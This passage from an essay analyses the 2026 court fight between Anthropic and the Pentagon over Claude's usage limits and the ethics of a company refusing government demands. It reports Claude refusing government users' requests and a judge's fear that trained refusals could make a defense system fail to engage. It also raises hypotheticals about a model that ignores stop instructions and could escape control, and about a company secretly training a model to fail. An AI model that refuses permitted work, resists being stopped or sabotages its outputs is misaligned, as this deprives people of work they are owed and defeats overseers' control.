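In the D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), Judge Gregory Katsas took the Pentagon's worry much more seriously. Anthropic admits it trains Claude to refuse some tasks, and Claude had refused requests from government users more than once. There was also a dispute over whether the contract barred using Claude in an overseas operation that was still under way. RedState's *DC Circuit Backs Pentagon in AI Showdown With Anthropic* (2026) reports that Anthropic's filings included press accounts identifying the operation as the capture of the Venezuelan leader Nicolás Maduro in January.

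So far the two limits had existed only in writing. MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation* quotes Katsas's concern that Anthropic could enforce such limits through training, and that a "critical defense system" might then "fail to engage". Tests of the current model would not remove this worry. At the May hearing, Katsas pointed out that the military would need a new model within three months and that it would be "totally different" from the current one, according to Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026). Judge Neomi Rao, who joined his opinion, called the technology a "fundamental black box", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*.

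Anthropic replied that Congress had meant the law for saboteurs. The majority found that the word "manipulate" does not always imply a bad motive. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* explains that the judges thought the law concerns what a supplier does to a product, not why. Katsas accepted that Anthropic had "noble intentions".

He also rejected the claim of retaliation, in a passage in Reason's *Anthropic’s “Supply Chain Risk” Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026). Anthropic had argued for limits on military AI since its founding, but the Pentagon gave it a contract in 2025 and kept negotiating after Amodei's long January essay on the subject. It acted only when the company finally refused the term.

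Some of this evidence is thin. One of the refusals was at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which was using the ordinary commercial Claude, and Lin found no sign that the agency was unhappy with how Anthropic fixed the problem. The complaint about the overseas operation was based on a remark by an unnamed Anthropic executive to a software supplier, and Amodei told the Pentagon before the designation that the company had no objection. In his memorandum justifying the designation, Michael also wrote that the risk grew when Anthropic became "increasingly hostile" in the press. The refusal may well have triggered the Pentagon's action, as Katsas says, but the memorandum shows that officials also cared about what Anthropic said in public.

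The worry about future models is harder to dismiss. Testers can find refusals that occur in ordinary use, but a battlefield may produce a situation that no test covered. A commander who depends on Claude would be right to care about this even if he admired Anthropic's principles. The worry applies to every company's models, though, since all of them are trained to refuse some requests. Anthropic differs in stating its limits and holding to them, which arguably makes its products easier to predict, though Katsas would still see a predictable refusal as a problem.

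This seems a good reason for the Pentagon not to buy Claude, but it is a weaker reason to classify the seller as a security threat. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson, who had called the designation "a spectacular overreach" at the hearing, dissented on this point. In her dissent, quoted by MeriTalk, she says Congress wanted to protect government systems from dangers such as foreign sabotage. She warns that under the majority's reading, a contractor must agree to the Secretary's demands or risk being labeled a national-security threat.

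The judges disagreed about what the Pentagon may do to a company that refuses, and none of them held that Anthropic had to accept the clause. Lin wrote that the Pentagon could simply have stopped buying Claude, and Amodei had repeatedly offered to help it switch to another supplier.

On 13 October, Anthropic asked the D.C. Circuit to have either the same three judges or the full court reconsider its ruling. According to The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*, the company argues that the majority stretched a law about hostile foreign actors to cover nearly every contractor, ignored evidence of retaliation, and contradicted earlier decisions on due process. It also says that Hegseth bypassed the notice and chance to respond that the law requires. Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, argues that the majority relied on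 a dictionary when Congress's own words pointed to a narrower meaning.

Foretek (2026), in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*, reports that the government opposed the petition on 18 November, saying that the case raises no legal question of broad significance. Two days later Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, predicted that the full court would probably hear the case, because it had reversed three major rulings that favoured the executive since 2018. Meanwhile, according to Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA*, Lin's injunction still blocks the broader measures, but the Pentagon may keep Claude out of its own contracts.

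### The argument from democratic authority

Hegseth wrote on 27 February that the president and the American people would determine the destiny of the armed forces, "not unelected tech executives". The America First Policy Institute, a think tank that filed the only outside brief supporting the government, makes the same argument more calmly. Its *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* says that only officials who answer to the president and the voters should decide how the country fights. A vendor that can withhold or alter a critical technology, or attach conditions to it, creates a risk even if it intends no sabotage.

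Palmer Luckey, who founded the weapons company Anduril, has pointed out that even a seemingly uncontroversial rule against targeting innocent civilians requires somebody to decide who counts as a civilian and what counts as targeting one. If the rule is in a supplier's contract, the supplier may end up deciding.

Ben Thompson, who writes the technology newsletter Stratechery, argues in *Anthropic and Alignment* (2026) that if AI becomes as powerful as its builders expect, the American government will not tolerate a private company that controls it and claims independence. He says he is describing how power works, not how it ought to work. His prediction may be right, and a prudent board would plan for it. But a prediction that a government will punish a company for refusing its demands is not a reason to think the refusal is wrong.

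According to the argument from authority, refusal is wrong because citizens have authorised elected officials to decide how the country defends itself, within the law. A company that forbids lawful uses of an important tool takes part of that decision for itself without authorisation.

The terms determine whether the company is making the decision. Someone who lends the lifeguard a boat on condition that he not use it after dark has not taken over the beach, because the lifeguard can refuse and find another boat. If the owner demands a phone call during each rescue, he is close to running the beach. According to a declaration by Michael, Anthropic's leaders suggested in December 2025 that the Pentagon would have to call them in real time to get an exception to one of the limits. Lin found no evidence that Anthropic wanted any role in operations beyond its usage limits. But if Michael's account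 is accurate, the suggestion was a bad one, because it would have involved a company official in a military decision as it was being made, whereas commanders can plan around a fixed limit.

The number of suppliers also matters. Hegseth told Anthropic that he had many others to choose from, so it seems the company did not hold a veto. If Claude had been the only model good enough, Anthropic's conditions would have determined what the military could do, and the company would have had a stronger reason to leave disputed questions to officials.

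A defender of deference can argue that the law already contains the limits citizens have chosen. If surveillance law is out of date, Congress should change it, and Amodei can lobby for that like anyone else. This is a good answer to a company that wants to impose its own view of privacy on the country. But Congress has not required any company to help the government carry out mass surveillance. A citizen can accept that a practice is legal and still decline to do the work, as a doctor may decline to assist at a legal execution.

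### The argument for refusing

Anthropic's supporters mostly accept that the Pentagon can choose its tools. Just Security argues that judges should give considerable deference to an operational judgement, such as whether to use Claude in a weapons system, but not to a legal sanction that pressures third parties not to deal with the company. Dean Ball, who worked on AI policy in the Trump White House, likewise thinks the Pentagon could walk away from the contract but should not try to destroy the company that refused it. He signed a brief supporting Anthropic, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

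Former officials also argued that the refusal serves national security. Foretek (2026), in *Catholic Scholars, Ex-Nat'l Security Officials Back Anthropic*, reports that Leon Panetta, a former CIA director, and others told the court on 20 October that Anthropic's position strengthens the American lead in AI. If they are right, Anthropic disagreed with the Pentagon about national security rather than disregarding it. Their experience makes this claim worth hearing but does not give the company authority, because they no longer hold office and their successors reached the opposite view.

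Catholic theologians filed briefs arguing that Anthropic's position conforms with Church teaching. Their March filing, Hanson Bridgett's *Brief of Amici Curiae in Support of Petitioner* (2026), cites a letter on AI that the American bishops issued in 2025. Four decades earlier, the bishops had told workers in nuclear plants that some of them could stay in good conscience and others could not. A company that declines one kind of work asks for a similar freedom to follow its conscience.

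This argument is strongest where the work falls under a prohibition, as using a weapon that cannot reliably tell soldiers from children very probably would. Mass surveillance is a harder case, because people disagree about when gathering information about someone wrongs them, and how much surveillance a country permits is partly a political question. Anthropic does not refuse military work in general. RedState notes that the company permits the use of Claude in developing weapons. Amodei's objection to autonomous weapons depended on what Claude could do at the time, so unlike a pacifist's objection, it might no longer apply if a later model became reliable.

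If a company permits all but two uses of its model, officials know what they lack, and they can get it from another supplier or ask Congress to act. Slowing development interferes less with official decisions because it places no conditions on what soldiers may do. But it withholds a capability from everyone, including hospitals and the company's own customers, and officials may not know what they have lost. The company should therefore justify refusing a use by the harm the use would do, and a slowdown by the dangers of the model itself. It cannot justify a slowdown merely by pointing to uses it could have refused.

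### Requests, threats and lawful orders

Officials may ask a company for something, threaten it with consequences, or give it an order that a law authorises. A request gives the company a reason to help, sometimes a strong one, because officials may know about dangers the company doesn't. A threat shows how badly officials want something but gives them no more authority. Hegseth's ultimatum was a threat. Lawfare reports that within days the administration apparently dropped the idea of using the Defense Production Act and chose the designation instead.

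The Defense Production Act lets the president make firms put government orders for national defence ahead of their other work. Because citizens authorised the Act through their representatives in Congress, a company owes such an order a respect that it does not owe an angry post on social media. If Anthropic had received such an order, it could still have questioned its reach. The Commerce Department's rules normally let a supplier reject an order if the buyer will not accept the supplier's regular terms of sale, or if the supplier does not make the product. Courts have never had to decide whether Anthropic's usage limits count as terms of sale, or whether Claude without them would be a different product.

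The American constitution may also limit such orders. In *The First Amendment Argument Anthropic Didn’t Make* (2026), Özden argues that Anthropic would have had to create new models that would carry out mass surveillance and fire weapons. He compares the company with the web designer in *303 Creative v. Elenis* (2023), who the Supreme Court ruled could not be forced to make websites for same-sex weddings. The comparison works only if dropping the limits required a new model. Lin found that the limits for military users were purely contractual, which suggests that much of what the Pentagon wanted required only a contract change.

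A company doesn't need a public mandate to challenge a national-security order in court, because it accepts that someone else will settle the question. In April 1952, during the Korean War, President Truman seized the country's steel mills to prevent a strike. The steel companies sued while the government held the mills, and two months later the Supreme Court ruled six to three that Truman had exceeded his authority. In 2016 Apple went to court after a judge ordered it to write software that would help the FBI open a dead gunman's phone. The government withdrew when it found another way in.

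Dow said the government had compelled it to supply Agent Orange under this same Act. Compulsion can excuse a company for supplying what it would not have chosen to supply, but not for helping with something prohibited. A company ordered to give such help may refuse, even if the order is lawful, provided it does so openly and accepts the penalty. It may not hand over a model it has secretly trained to fail. That would be sabotage under both statutes Hegseth used, and it would leave soldiers relying on a model the company knew was broken.

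### Three cases

Suppose the leading American AI company has nearly finished its next model, and early tests suggest that the model sometimes ignores instructions to stop. The company's directors want to halt training for six months. The company is three months ahead of its nearest domestic competitor, so the pause would shorten the American lead by about three months.

**If the government says nothing,** no duty requires the company to go on. The directors know about the three months and should consider them, but they may judge that the danger of an uncontrolled model is greater. Officials do have a claim to early warning, because they may know something about a foreign rival that could change the directors' decision, or may want to help the company solve the problem faster. They can't share that information or offer help in time if they learn of the pause from a newspaper.

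If the directors decide to continue, the government's silence is a poor defence, because officials who have never seen the test results have not judged this model. The directors would have to justify the danger themselves to the people at risk.

**The government tells the company to continue.** If the president only says in a speech that the country must win the race, the company has a reason to reconsider but no obligation to continue. It should show officials the test results. They may be able to explain why three months matter so much, and the company should listen because judging foreign threats is their job.

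If officials issue an order under the Defense Production Act that covers only models the company already sells, the company should normally comply, even if it dislikes the administration. An order to finish training the dangerous model is harder to accept. The company could first ask a court whether the Act allows such an order. If the court said yes, the company would face a government that had weighed the risk on behalf of Americans and decided to accept it.

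The company's view might then deserve less weight. If outside experts had examined the tests and thought the danger slight, a board that refused would be putting its own guess above that of people with authority to decide. But if the experts agreed that the model might well escape control and kill many people, the order would not make building it permissible. The American government has no authority to accept that risk for people in Lagos or London, and a duty to protect Americans would be an odd reason for endangering Americans too. The company could refuse and say why, and its engineers could also refuse individually.

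If another company accepted the order, the first company's refusal would not make the world much safer, but it would keep the first company from doing wrong. The argument that a competitor would do it anyway is somewhat persuasive when a company is choosing between two harmless products. It is much less persuasive when the product may kill people, for the same reason that a hired killer cannot defend himself by saying someone else would have done it.

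Suppose now that the tests worry officials more than they worry the directors, and the government asks for a halt. The directors think the model is safe enough and fear that China will catch up. A law or valid order would bind them, although they could challenge it in court. A request with no legal force does not create a strict duty, and Friedman would say that executives may keep making money until the law stops them.

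The directors can't, however, refuse the request on national-security grounds. They claim that the country needs the model, but the officials responsible for the country's defence, who can see both the tests and the intelligence reports, have just said that it needs a halt more. The company's lack of a mandate counts heavily against it here. The directors may give officials any overlooked evidence and argue in public that the policy is mistaken. If they carry on training in the meantime, they have to rely on the company's commercial interest, which is a weak reason to continue something the government considers dangerous to the public.

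Officials can abuse such a request. Lin's findings show that high officials may invoke security to punish a critic, and a president might ask one company to halt while his friends' companies continued. The directors would then have good grounds to demand reasons and equal treatment, and perhaps to refuse if none came. Still, a company that pauses for a month to contest the request loses only that month, whereas if it continues and the officials are right about the model, the harm may be irreversible.
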